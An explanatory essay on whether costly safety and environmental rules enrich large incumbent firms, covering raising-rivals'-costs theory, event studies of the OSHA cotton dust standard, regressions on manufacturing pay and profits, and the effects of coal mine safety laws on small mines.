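# Evidence on whether safety and environmental rules favoured large established firms

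## How can a costly rule leave a regulated firm better off?

A safety or environmental rule can leave a firm better off if it costs that firm a little and its competitors a lot. All of them must spend money on things like ventilation, filters, inspections, records and staff, but the expense may force the competitors to shrink or close. The higher price that follows can be worth more to the surviving firm than the rule costs it. Economists have disputed since at least the 1950s that such rules leave every regulated firm poorer. The argument has come up about factory safety, clean air, banking and privacy law, and now about safety obligations for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

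People in political debates usually shorten the argument to "regulation favours big companies", which combines two claims. The first is that large firms lose less from a rule than their smaller rivals do, which is a relative advantage. The second is that large firms are more profitable with the rule than they would have been without it, which is an absolute gain. A rule can easily reduce every firm's profits while hurting small firms more than large ones.

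*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985), a study of American workplace-safety and pollution rules, named two effects that a rule can have on a firm. The direct effect is what the rule costs the firm. The indirect effect is what the firm gains or loses because the rule changes its rivals' costs. It can be a loss if the rivals comply more cheaply. Bartel and Thomas thought that people who look only at direct effects commonly make the mistake of presuming that all firms oppose such rules.

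### Raising rivals' costs

The standard theory comes from antitrust, where lawyers had long worried about predatory pricing, in which a big firm sells at a loss until a rival gives up. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a firm would do better to make its rival's production more expensive. The firm doesn't have to sell at a loss, and it gains even if the rival stays in the market, because a rival with higher costs cuts its output straight away. A government rule can raise rivals' costs in this way. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out competitors and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

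Their model has one dominant firm and a "competitive fringe" of small firms that take the market price as given. The dominant firm serves the demand the fringe leaves over, called its residual demand. When the fringe's costs go up, the fringe offers less at any price, and the dominant firm can charge more for the quantity it already makes. Its profit rises if that price goes up by more than its own average cost does.

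How far the price rises depends on how readily customers and producers react. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, worked this out for a government rule in a market where no firm controls the price. In the simplest case, where all firms respond to price in the same proportion, the result is:

price rise = average rise in marginal cost ÷ (1 + demand elasticity ÷ supply elasticity)

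Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, and an elasticity is the percentage by which quantity changes when the price changes by one per cent. Suppose a rule adds $1 to marginal cost and the supply elasticity is 2. If customers have few alternatives and their demand elasticity is 0.5, the price rises by $0.80. If they switch readily and their elasticity is 4, it rises by about $0.33. In the extreme case where customers will not pay more than the old price, it does not rise.

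The price changes with the cost of the marginal units, which barely cover their cost, while a firm's profit depends on the gap between that price and its own average cost. A rule that falls mainly on each firm's most expensive units can therefore enrich the whole industry, because it makes the firms cut output together, much as a cartel would. The firms whose costs rise most may lose little if they were barely making money to begin with.

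These arguments show only what is possible. In their retrospective *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman, one of the original theorists, and his colleague Higgins insist that whether the theory fits a market is a question of fact. Scheffman's work on the theory began with a Federal Trade Commission case against the large oil companies, which the agency suspected of bidding up the price of crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. The theory could be made to work in principle, but the data showed that the independents were gaining market share, partly because the large companies were selling them more.

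### When the cost is fixed

Many compliance costs do not grow with output. A firm files the same report whether it makes a thousand units or a million. Such a fixed cost can raise the price by changing which firms are in the market, but not in the way just described, because it does not change marginal cost.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, modelled how a costly rule can leave a regulated firm better off. A simple example illustrates their two-firm version. Two identical firms with no production costs share a market in which the price is $100 minus the number of units sold. When they compete, they earn about $1,111 each, while a single firm would earn $2,500. If a new rule costs each firm $1,200 and both stay, both lose money. If one leaves, the other keeps $1,300, which is more than it earned before the rule. If the rule costs each firm more than about $1,389,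 even a firm left with a monopoly is worse off than before the rule.

The surviving firm here gains even though it pays exactly what its rival would have paid and is no larger or more efficient. According to Hviid and Olczak, a rise in variable costs typically does not benefit a firm under those conditions. But they still have to explain why one of two identical firms stays and the other leaves. Their explanation is that one firm brought about the cost increase, which would have made no sense unless it planned to stay. Where no firm sought the rule, something else must determine which one survives, and size is the obvious candidate.

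Suppose two firms sell the same product, and a rule costs every firm $500,000 a year, however much it produces. Some other small producers close, and the price rises by $2.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Output a year | 1,000,000 units | 50,000 units |
| Cost of the rule | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Cost per unit | $0.50 | $10 |
| Extra revenue if the price rises by $2 | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
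| Change in profit | +$1,500,000 | −$400,000 |
| Change in profit if imports hold the price down | −$500,000 | −$500,000 |

The table shows that a firm gains in absolute terms only if the price rises by more than its own compliance cost per unit. This assumes its output stays constant; a firm that expands as its rivals close may do better. With a $2 rise, firms making more than 250,000 units a year gain. With a $0.30 rise, even the large firm loses $200,000.

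The argument often leaves out the case in the last row, where foreign producers not covered by the rule will supply any amount at the old price. Closures at home then don't change the price, and both firms are $500,000 poorer. The large firm still has a relative advantage, since the rule costs it $0.50 a unit against the small firm's $10, but it doesn't gain from the rule.

New domestic competitors can also hold the price down. Suppose anyone could build a plant like the large firm's, and such a plant would have just broken even before the rule. The rule adds $0.50 a unit to its costs. If the price rises by more than that, building a plant becomes profitable, and new plants bring the price down until the large firm's gain is gone. The price can stay $2 higher only if something else keeps entrants out, such as scarce sites, a patent, or an investment too big to risk.

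### Why one rule costs firms different amounts

In *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013) distinguish three sources of uneven cost. The worked example has one of these, a compliance asymmetry, in which the same rule, equally enforced, costs some firms more per unit of output than others. This is usually because of fixed costs, but it can also happen when pollution equipment only comes in large sizes.

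An enforcement asymmetry arises when the regulator inspects or penalises some kinds of firm more than others. It can favour either large or small firms. Bartel and Thomas found that federal safety enforcement was heavier, per worker, against small firms, whereas Becker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may rarely if ever visit the smallest plants, which could then skip pollution control without much risk.

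A statutory asymmetry exists when a rule itself sets different duties for different firms. Often it favours small firms. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consult a small-business panel and consider lighter options for small entities when it drafts a rule. A statutory asymmetry can also favour existing plants through grandfathering, which exempts them from standards that new plants must meet. Authors use these terms differently, and Bartel and Thomas classed tighter standards for new plants as a matter of enforcement, even though inspectors have no choice about applying them.

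These forces overlap and can offset one another. If a rule has high fixed costs but exempts some small firms, and inspectors are lax with the rest, it might cost small firms less per unit than large ones. A researcher who saw only the firms' spending would have trouble separating these effects.

### Large, established, or already compliant

The phrase "big incumbents" confuses size with incumbency. An incumbent is any firm already operating in a market when a rule takes effect, and many incumbents are small. A rule may favour firms because they are large, because they entered the market first, or because they already do what it requires. Writers regularly cite evidence of one of these advantages as evidence of another.

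*The Political Economy of Federal Regulatory Activity* (Leone and Jackson, 1981) shows that the established mills that gain from a rule need not be large. It simulated the effect of the 1972 federal water-pollution law on 64 American tissue-paper mills, using engineering estimates of each mill's costs. In the short run, the standards due in 1983 would raise the price by about $3 a ton, while compliance would cost an average of $11.82 a ton. Only two mills, with under 2 per cent of the industry's capacity between them, had costs low enough to gain.

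In the long run, however, old mills wear out, and the price has to be high enough to make a new one worth building. Leone and Jackson put that price at $679 a ton with the standards and $669 without them. The $10 difference is a "price umbrella" over every existing mill, large or small, and they concluded that it would raise existing producers' profits. By the condition above, that slightly overstates the gain. A $10 rise does not cover the average compliance cost of $11.82, so only mills with below-average costs would gain, unless the rise came nearer the top of the $10 to $15 range they also give. Either way, the protection depends on whether a mill already exists, and hardly at all on its size.

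A rule can also help firms that already comply with it. Bartel and Thomas expected safety rules to help unionised firms, because unions had already bargained for safer workplaces and the rules would make non-union competitors catch up. In the worked example, a firm making 50,000 units that had always met the standard would pay nothing extra and gain $100,000 from the $2 price rise, making it the smallest winner in the market.

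Bartel and Thomas measure what they call firm size by the average size of an establishment, meaning a single plant. A large company with forty small factories would therefore count as small.

### What the studies measure

Researchers cannot observe the same firm with and without a rule at the same time, so they rely on indirect evidence. Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the theory.

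The most common evidence compares compliance spending across firms of different sizes. It measures direct effects and can show a relative disadvantage, but it doesn't include prices, so it can't show that anyone gained. It can also mislead about the burden, because a plant that reports no spending might be clean, exempt, or ignoring the law. In the census data that Becker and colleagues used, about 22 per cent of plants reported spending nothing on running pollution controls. The share was 51 per cent among the smallest plants and 5 per cent among the largest.

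Profits come closer to the question, since they include direct and indirect effects together. The difficulty is working out what profits would have been otherwise, and accounting data are a rough guide to profit in any case. Some of the gain may also go to employees, if a strong union captures it, which is why Bartel and Thomas studied wages alongside profits. Their statistical model is a useful illustration of how relative advantage gets mistaken for absolute gain. Leaving out its terms for unions and region, the effect on profits of a little more regulation is

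*a* + *b* × plant size

where they expected *a* to be negative and *b* positive. A positive *b* means only that profits suffer less where plants are larger. For an absolute gain the whole sum has to be above zero, at a size that real plants reach. If *a* were −4 and *b* were 0.01 per worker, a plant with 100 workers would lose 3 and one with 300 would lose 1. Nobody would gain below 400 workers, however statistically significant *b* was.

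When company accounts are poor, researchers can use share prices instead. An event study tests whether the shares of affected companies moved more than the general market would explain on days when news about a rule came out. The unexplained part of the movement, called the abnormal return, in principle captures every effect investors expect the rule to have on future profits. But those expectations may be wrong, and the method covers only companies with traded shares, which leaves out most small firms. It also needs a date on which investors learned something. When Congress passed the water-pollution law in 1972, as Leone and Jackson note, the EPA had not yet written the standards that would decide which mills paid most, so share prices that week could not have reflected them.

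Closures are less direct evidence of who lost than they seem. Of the five tissue mills that Leone and Jackson expected to close, only one was among the fifteen with the highest clean-up costs per ton, but all five were among the ten most expensive to run. The rule would have closed mills that were already failing, and anyone counting closures would have attributed all five to the rule.

Entry is harder to study because firms that never opened leave no record. Researchers have to compare the number of new firms across industries, places or periods with stricter and looser rules. Finding fewer new firms under stricter rules suggests that incumbents of every size faced less competition, but whether they profited from it still depends on the price they could charge.

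An increase in a large firm's market share after a rule takes effect is weak evidence that the rule raised its profits. Salop and colleagues proved that changes in output do not necessarily predict changes in profit. After a rule, a group of firms can produce less and earn more, while its rivals produce more and earn less.

None of these measures includes a rule's benefits to the people it is meant to protect, such as less lung disease or cleaner rivers, because those benefits don't appear in firms' accounts. Bartel and Thomas called the rules they studied predatory, but conceded that their argument was strictly incomplete because they had not tested whether the rules' benefits to society exceeded the costs. For environmental regulation, IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* puts the benefits in lives saved and illness averted well above the costs of compliance.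 A rule whose benefits exceed its costs can still make some of the firms it regulates richer.

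## Did the cotton dust standard benefit large textile firms?

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, reported that a costly workplace-health rule limiting cotton dust in American textile mills had raised the share prices of the firms it regulated. If they were right, those firms gained in absolute terms. Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, re-examined the rule using more exact dates. Their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 per cent of their market value, and they found no advantage for the larger ones. The second study has the stronger design, though neither provides much evidence about small mills.

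### What the rule required

Breathing cotton dust can cause byssinosis, or "brown lung", which begins with chest tightness on the first day of the working week and can end in permanent disability. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court cited estimates that at least 35,000 working and retired mill workers, or one in twelve, had the most disabling form.

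In June 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set a limit of 200 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre of air where mills make yarn, and 750 where they weave it. The old limit was equivalent to roughly 500 in many of the early stages of yarn-making. Mills had four years to comply, mainly by installing ventilation and changing how they cleaned. They had to supply respirators until then, and they also had to monitor the air, train their workers and pay for annual medical examinations. OSHA estimated the cost to the whole industry at $656.5 million.

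How hard it was to comply depended a good deal on what a mill made. Coarse yarn, the kind in denim, gives off more dust. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985), a review that revised the rule, reports that an executive of Cone Mills, a major cotton user, described compliance in that work as a "monumental" problem. OSHA gave spinners of coarse yarn two more years. This difference between products put a large denim producer at a disadvantage.

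The industry challenged the rule in court, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in June 1981, holding that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it required OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) credits the dust reductions with cutting crippling respiratory disease from 20 per cent of the textile workforce to about 1 per cent.

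### How an event study works

To work out an abnormal return, the researcher takes an earlier period without news about the rule and measures how a firm's shares usually move with the market. This gives two numbers: α, the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β, the percentage by which the share moves when the market moves by 1 per cent. Then:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

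If α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market falls by 1 per cent on the day of a court ruling, the share should fall by 1.2 per cent. If it falls by 3.2 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −2 per cent. The researcher averages the abnormal returns of the affected firms for each day around the event, adds up these averages, and checks whether the total is larger than the random movements of ordinary weeks. Averaging over firms in one industry removes less of the randomness than averaging across industries would, because changes in cotton prices or foreign competition tend to move all textile shares together.

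Share prices respond only to changes in what investors expect. Say a firm's shares would be worth $100 without the rule and $80 with it. If investors think the rule has a 70 per cent chance of surviving in court, they will pay $86. When the court upholds it, the price falls 7 per cent to $80, although the rule has cost shareholders 20 per cent. The rest of the loss came earlier, as the rule grew more likely. A researcher who looked only at the day of the ruling would find about a third of the effect.

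News about the cotton dust standard came out over at least seven years. A government research institute recommended a strict limit in 1974, and OSHA asked for comments on it a few months later. OSHA formally proposed the rule in December 1976 and issued the final version in June 1978. An appeals court upheld it in 1979, and the Supreme Court did so in 1981. The outcome remained uncertain into 1981. After the Supreme Court heard the case that January, the Secretary of Labor asked it to let OSHA reconsider the rule, but the Court refused.

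A researcher can try to capture the effect of leaked news by using a longer period, but returns over that period also reflect all the other news. Random movements grow roughly with the square root of the number of days. If the abnormal return on a group of textile shares typically varies by 1 per cent a day, it will vary by about 1.7 per cent over three days and by about 16 per cent over a year of trading. By the usual standard, an effect must be about twice that size to be distinguished from chance, so even a 30 per cent gain or loss over a year could be luck.

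### Why the two studies disagree

According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick used monthly returns on fourteen textile firms over twelve months and took 1980 as the year the standard came into effect. Abnormal returns were positive for both cotton firms and firms working with man-made fibres. Hughes and colleagues found no advantage for larger cotton firms and present this as a contrast with the earlier results.

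The theory predicts the gain at the man-made fibre firms. A mill that handles no cotton has no cotton dust to control, so the standard would affect it only indirectly, by raising its rivals' costs. For the cotton firms to gain too, the price of their products had to rise by more than their own costs.

But investors' response to the rule is hard to measure in 1980, because its text had been public since 1978 and OSHA dates most of its provisions for textile mills to 1981. Much of the news in 1980 also favoured the mills. The Supreme Court ruled in a case about benzene that OSHA must show a significant risk before it regulates, and then agreed to hear the textile industry's appeal. OSHA suspended the rule for cotton warehouses. In November the country elected Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against federal regulation. Cotton shares may have risen because investors thought the rule might never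 be enforced.

That explanation doesn't fit the man-made fibre firms, which should have lost if their cotton rivals were going to be spared the standard. A good year for textile shares in general would explain both results, and a twelve-month period can't rule that out.

Hughes and colleagues used daily returns around seventeen events in the history of the standard. No single event moved share prices by a statistically significant amount, but the effect of each could have been too small to detect. A fall of 23 per cent spread evenly over seventeen events is about 1.5 per cent each, and with the 1 per cent daily variation assumed above, a three-day reaction would have to reach about 3.5 per cent to be significant. Adding the events together makes a real effect easier to detect, but the combined estimate was still imprecise. They concluded that investors expected the standard to hurt the industry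 or leave it unaffected, with the likely loss somewhere between an insignificant amount and OSHA's original cost estimate. The 23 per cent is the best guess within a wide range, but the range does not include a clear gain.

Short periods around dated news are a better test than a full year, and using seventeen events covers more of the leaks than using one. But this design depends more on the researchers' judgement, because they have to decide which events count and whether each one made a strict rule more or less likely.

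A third study, Freedman and Stagliano's *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* (1991), supports the same conclusion as Hughes and colleagues. It examined the Supreme Court's decision and found that cotton textile shares fell, after adjusting for risk. They fell less at companies that had already published figures for what the standard might cost them, as one would expect if investors had already marked down those companies' shares.

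Competition from imports may explain why cotton firms would have lost from the standard. According to Feroz and colleagues, Hughes and colleagues had indirect evidence that foreign producers would readily send more cloth if the American price rose. If so, domestic mills could not have raised their prices much.

Maloney and McCormick's sample had fourteen firms, while the industry's trade association, the American Textile Manufacturers Institute, represented about 175 companies at the time. All fourteen were listed companies, so comparing the larger firms with the smaller ones leaves out the small private mills.

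### Half the forecast cost

OSHA estimated that the cotton dust standard actually cost about half what it had forecast. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that the standard improved workers' health about as much as expected, at a much lower cost than anticipated. He still thought the costs far exceeded the value of the results, and that much cheaper methods could have achieved something similar. If investors relied on OSHA's forecast, the 23 per cent fall in share prices probably overstates what shareholders eventually lost.

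Estimates of the cotton dust standard's cost depend on how much spending on new machinery is attributed to it. Centaur Associates, a consulting firm hired by OSHA, estimated that mills had spent $143 million on equipment because of the rule and would have to spend another $102 million. In a trade association survey, about 50 companies reported spending $310 million by the end of 1981 and expected to spend $150 million more. Their total was nearly twice Centaur's, though they were only part of the industry. Much of the gap arose because Centaur counted all of the ventilation but only 17.5 per cent of the new production machines, reasoning that the machines also sped up production.

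Open-end spinning releases less dust because it encloses the fibres, and it ran four to five times as fast as the older method. In 1980 *The Economist* wrote that tighter dust rules had given the American industry "a leg up" by making it throw out old equipment.

The extra productivity counts as a gain from the rule only if mills were wrong to put off buying machines that would have paid for themselves. Some mills may have made that mistake. OSHA quotes a report for Congress in which managers who disliked the rule admitted that it had made them modernise sooner, and sometimes more systematically. According to the same report, these plants had to modernise to survive. An executive speaking for the trade association agreed that the standard had perhaps slightly sped up modernisation at companies where it was already under way, but he also credited demand for wider and better fabrics. Most of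 the extra productivity would probably have come a few years later without the rule.

The textile workers' union tried to show OSHA that complying had paid off, using the strong results of seven firms that had largely met the standard. The National Cotton Council, a trade body, replied that these firms' profits, relative to net worth, had been 20 per cent above the industry average in the four years before 1978 and were 2 per cent below it in the four years after. The union's consultant answered that the seven firms' returns had been falling before 1978 and had risen by 9 per cent a year since. Both statements can be true if other firms' profits grew faster. The Council's comparison is more relevant to relative advantage, and it suggests that the early compliers became less profitable relative to the industry. But it ends in 1982, when many of their rivals had yet to pay for their own equipment,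 and seven firms are too few to establish much.

### Were the surviving firms more efficient?

Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 rather than share prices. They used data envelopment analysis to compare a group of firms' results in each year with its results in the other years. A year counts as efficient if no other year, or combination of years, had higher revenue without higher assets, equity or costs. A "stability index" measures how much worse a year's figures could get before the year stopped being efficient. The index is negative for years that are already inefficient.

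The average index for the 28 textile companies that stayed in the database throughout was slightly below zero up to 1980 and 0.032 from 1981. Feroz and colleagues concluded that the regulation had forced out inefficient firms, rewarded the survivors, and benefited large firms more than small ones.

The index varied widely from year to year. It was negative in five of the eleven years from 1981, including 1982 and 1983, when mills were still installing the equipment. More than half of the total for the period comes from 1991, a decade after the ruling. Without 1991, the average drops to about 0.015.

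Imports probably account for some of the rise. The model scores a year higher when the industry faced more imports, on the reasoning that revenue is harder to maintain against more foreign competition. As imports grew, later years would tend to score better even if the firms had changed nothing.

Feroz and colleagues treated the clothing industry as directly affected, but OSHA notes that the 1978 standard was in force only for making yarn, preparing it for the loom and weaving. Companies that cut and sew finished cloth had little to comply with. Yet the average index for surviving clothing firms also rose after 1980, from 0.002 to 0.017. Whatever caused that rise probably affected textile firms too.

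The gap between large and small firms, at least, does not seem to predate the standard. Feroz and colleagues give averages for the full period and for the years from 1981, and from these one can work out roughly what the earlier years must have been:

| Average stability index, surviving textile firms | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1980 (implied) | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1981–1991 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
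| 1974–1991 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Large and small firms have almost the same average on the index before 1981, and large firms have a higher average afterwards. But the index measures each group against its own best and worst years, so the higher average means that large firms' good years stood out more from their other years, not that they were more efficient than small firms. The yearly swings are also several times larger than the gap between the groups, and Feroz and colleagues acknowledge that the usual statistical tests do not apply to these figures.

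Survivorship is a further problem, because firms that lasted until 1991 are likely to be ones that improved, with or without a dust rule. The number of small textile firms in the database fell by 43 per cent over the period, against 24 per cent for large ones, while in clothing the two rates were about equal. But the total number of textile firms fell at nearly the same pace before and after the standard arrived, by about 2.6 per cent a year from 1974 to 1980 and about 3 per cent a year from then until 1991. A firm that left the database had not necessarily closed, since firms also drop out when they merge or move into another line of business.

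### Why the industry came to defend the rule

The trade association that had fought the standard in the Supreme Court told OSHA two years later to leave the dust limits alone, arguing that mills had already committed most of the money. It attached conditions, including the extra time for coarse yarn. Viscusi saw the same change and wrote that large firms now seemed to have a vested interest in keeping the standard as it was.

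A large mill may oppose repeal of the rule even if the rule made it poorer. Suppose a mill has spent $1 million on dust control, and the rule, by burdening its rivals, adds $400,000 to the mill's revenue over the years. The mill is $600,000 worse off than if OSHA had never acted, so it was right to fight the rule at first. But repeal would take away the $400,000 without bringing back the $1 million, so the mill will now oppose repeal.

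In the early 1980s many rivals had yet to pay for compliance. The association thought the companies that answered its survey were probably the more progressive ones, and that the industry as a whole had considerably more than a third of its spending still to come. Centaur estimated that an average-sized plant that had done little so far might need to spend up to $600,000 a year in 1983 and 1984, when a plant of that size could expect a cash flow of about $479,000. The plant would recover more than half of that spending through its new machinery, but only later.

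These figures separate mills that had already paid to comply from mills that had not. Large companies may well have been more common in the first group, which would have given them a relative advantage while the others caught up. Share prices are still the best evidence on whether the rule also left large companies richer than they would have been without it, and the more careful studies of those prices found a loss or no clear effect.

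## Did workplace and product safety rules move income from small firms to large ones?

Share prices could not show how the cotton dust standard affected small private mills. Economists who studied American manufacturing, coal mining and mattress making used other evidence, such as pay, profits, closures and market shares. Their work provides good evidence that safety rules hurt small producers, above all small coal mines. The evidence that large firms became more profitable is much weaker. Much of the measured gain went to workers, especially union members.

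### Pay and profits in manufacturing

Bartel and Thomas used figures on manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. They measured regulation by the penalties OSHA imposed for safety violations and by what plants spent on running pollution controls. If rules help large firms at the expense of small ones, they reasoned, regulation should do less harm, or even some good, in industries with large plants. They expected the same for industries with strong unions and for those concentrated in the Northeast and Midwest ("the north" below). Leaving aside some detail, their model is:

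profit rate = regulation × (*a* + *b* × *S* + *c* × *U* + *d* × *N*) + other influences

*S* is the average number of workers per plant, *U* is the percentage of workers under union contracts, and *N* is the percentage of jobs in the north. The other influences include market concentration, advertising and growth in sales. The sum in brackets is the effect of a small increase in regulation. Again, *a* is expected to be negative and the other terms positive. A second equation of the same form explains average pay, because workers may capture some of the gain.

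The association between regulation and pay was more positive in industries with larger plants, and this difference was statistically significant. In industries with average values for unionisation and location, more regulation was associated with lower pay where plants were very small, and with higher pay where they averaged more than about 52 workers.

For profits, size at first made almost no difference. Bartel and Thomas suspected that its advantage fades in very large plants, so they added a term in *S*², which gave:

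effect on profits = −0.399 + 0.0015*S* − 0.0000044*S*² + 0.0036*U* + 0.0022*N*

Both size terms are now significant, but only at the lenient 10 per cent level. The table gives the two equations' estimates for industries with average unionisation (44 per cent) and an average share of jobs in the north (43 per cent). Pay and profits are in different units, so only the signs can be compared across columns.

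| Average workers per plant | Effect on pay | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limiting case) | −1.78 | −0.146 |
| 71.5 (median industry) | 0.69 | −0.061 |
| 110.6 (mean) | 2.04 | −0.033 |
| 520.7 (largest) | 16.2 | −0.56 |

The profit effect is negative at every size. It is closest to zero, at about −0.018, in industries whose plants average 170 workers. Bartel and Thomas say the advantage of size ends at 205 workers, which doesn't quite fit their coefficients, but the effect is negative there too. Larger plant size on its own therefore reduced an industry's losses up to a point, but never produced a gain. The losses were small. At the average level of penalties, an effect of −0.033 lowers an industry's return on assets by about 1.3 per cent of its value.

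The bottom row of the table differs from the 1985 working paper, where the figures are 5.57 for pay and −0.056 for profits. Neither figure follows from the paper's coefficients, and the second looks like a misplaced decimal point. Bartel and Thomas concluded that location affected pay more than size or unions did, but with the corrected pay figure of 16.2, size has the widest range.

The −0.56 estimate is still unreliable for large plants. Nine in ten of the industries had plants averaging 205 workers or fewer, and the squared term makes the curve fall ever more steeply beyond that range. Without that term, the effect would reach zero only at about 716 workers per plant, and no industry's average was above 521. Both versions therefore show a loss at every average plant size in the data.

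The estimated effect on profits becomes positive in industries that are more unionised or more concentrated in the north. With the other factors at their averages, an industry gains if unions cover more than about 54 per cent of its workers, or if more than about 58 per cent of its jobs are in the north. Bartel and Thomas concluded that "large, unionized firms in the Frostbelt" were gaining wealth, but plant size adds little to the estimated gain. In an industry where both percentages are 60, the effect is about +0.08 if plants average 170 workers and about +0.06 if they are of average size.

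They thought the pay and profit results might differ because workers took most of the gain, or because the profit figures were too poor to show it. They considered the second explanation likely and suggested giving more weight to the pay results. Their measure of profit is sales revenue less materials and labour, divided by the value of buildings and machines. It averages 87 per cent because it doesn't subtract spending on advertising, research and capital. The equation adjusts for several, but not all, of these expenses. If the profit data are unusable, though, the study has no direct evidence that any firm gained, since higher pay is a cost to the employer.

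Dangerous jobs often pay more, which could also explain the pay result. OSHA's penalties per worker are likely to be highest in dangerous industries, and the pay equation controls for age, education, sex and overtime, but not for injury rates. If large or unionised plants pay a bigger premium for danger, the equation would show much the same pattern even if no income moved from small firms.

### What industry averages hide

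The theory concerns rivals in the same market, but Bartel and Thomas compared industries with each other. An industry of ten plants of 100 workers has the same average plant size as one with a single plant of 910 and nine plants of 10. Only the second has small plants that a large rival could take business from. An industry made up entirely of big plants could show better results in their equation because compliance was cheap there, even if no plant gained from a competitor's costs.

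Penalties are also a doubtful measure of what a rule costs, because a firm that spends nothing on safety may pay much more in penalties than one that spends heavily and complies fully. Bartel and Thomas used penalties because the only survey of safety spending covered just 16 broad sectors. Their figures leave out violations of health standards, such as the one on cotton dust. They also cover only places where federal inspectors enforced the rules throughout the 1970s, which excludes Michigan, Illinois and New York. These omissions are odd because the study finds an advantage for the industrial north.

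The study used figures for actual spending on pollution control, but its model assumes that pollution rules favour the same kinds of industry as safety rules, in the same proportions. The estimates therefore could not show whether one set of rules helped large plants and the other did not.

### How mine safety laws affected small coal mines

Coal mining is a better test, because Congress first exempted small mines from federal safety rules and later removed the exemption. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, studied the effects of three laws. The first, in 1952, exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers. The exempt mines then increased their share of output, and Henderson attributed this to the law. That explanation is open to some doubt, because mines did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if many owners had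 cut their workforce to qualify.

Congress ended the exemption in 1966. Larger mines had been under the rules for over a decade, so the change raised costs almost entirely for their small rivals. Then, in 1969, after an explosion killed 78 men at Farmington, West Virginia, Congress passed a much stricter law for all coal mines. Henderson's figures for underground mines producing bituminous coal, the common kind, show how the industry changed:

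| Year | Mines | Workers per mine | Total workers (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 7,392 | 19.7 | 146,000 |
| 1965 | 6,229 | 18.2 | 113,000 |
| 1969 | 3,450 | 27.7 | 96,000 |
| 1973 | 1,737 | 64.0 | 111,000 |

In 1973 the industry employed nearly as many people underground as in 1965, but in little more than a quarter as many mines. The timing suggests the 1966 law as the first explanation. The number of mines fell by about 3 per cent a year in the early 1960s, then by about 14 per cent a year from 1965 to 1969. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 5,400 mines in 1969 instead of 3,450.

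The effect of the 1969 law is harder to isolate. Mines disappeared only slightly faster after it, at about 16 per cent a year, and some of those closures may have been a delayed result of the lost exemption. Neumann and Nelson's *Safety Regulation and Firm Size* (1982) nevertheless concluded that the law forced some small mines to shut and lowered productivity. Fuess and Loewenstein's *Further Analysis of the Theory of Economic Regulation* (1990) found that it drove out smaller, less safe mines and shifted production towards larger ones.

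Fuess and Loewenstein attribute the shift to the kind of protection the law required. A mine can protect its workers from dust with personal equipment, such as respirators, or with engineering controls, such as ventilation. Suppose respirators cost $100 a year per miner, while a ventilation system costs $10,000 a year regardless of the mine's size. Ventilation then costs $1,000 per miner in a mine with ten workers but $50 in a mine with 200. The small mine would choose respirators and the large one ventilation, so a law requiring ventilation raises costs only for the small mine.

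The 1969 law did not let mines use respirators instead of meeting the dust limit. A United Mine Workers representative had argued that respirators gave operators no reason to reduce the dust. The law also set a minimum airflow and required telephones, emergency shelters and at least two exits from each working section. The director of the Bureau of Mines told Congress that larger mines generally had several ways in and out already, while some very small ones would have to add a second.

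Small mines also lost a concession on electrical equipment. Regulators had classed mines as "gassy" or "non-gassy", and non-gassy mines could use machines that the government had not certified as safe around explosive gas. Small mines were usually non-gassy because they did not reach far enough into the hillside for gas to build up. In 1968 the average non-gassy mine was about one-ninth the size of the average gassy one. The 1969 law almost entirely abolished the distinction, although owners could keep some existing machines until they wore out.

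The safety case for that change was weak. According to official figures cited by Henderson, uncertified equipment in non-gassy mines caused 11 fires or explosions from 1952 to 1969, injuring 19 workers and killing none. The case for regulating small mines more strictly in general was stronger. From 1950 to 1965, the death rate per hour worked in mines with fewer than ten workers was on average about two and a half times that in mines with 20 or more. A National Academies study also found that larger mines tended to have lower death rates, even among mines working coal seams of similar thickness. So closing small mines could itself have made the industry safer.

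Researchers disagree about whether the 1969 law saved lives. Henderson found that deaths per ton of coal merely continued their earlier decline. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) credits the law's inspections, but not its fines, with lower rates of death and injury. Neumann and Nelson reported more non-fatal accidents after 1970, but the Bureau of Mines widened its definition of a reportable injury in 1972, which could explain some of the increase.

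### Did the large mines gain?

In Fuess's earlier dissertation, *An Equilibrium Market Model of the Effects of Government Safety Regulation*, whether safety rules move income to large firms depends on the type of rule. In the model, requiring engineering controls raises large firms' profits because some small firms close and the price goes up. Requiring measures whose cost depends on the amount of labour reduces large firms' profits. Fuess found that after 1969 large mines gained market share, small ones closed, and unionised miners won higher wages without losing jobs. These findings fit the model, but the gain in market share doesn't show that large mines' profits rose, because they could have expanded while earning less on each ton.

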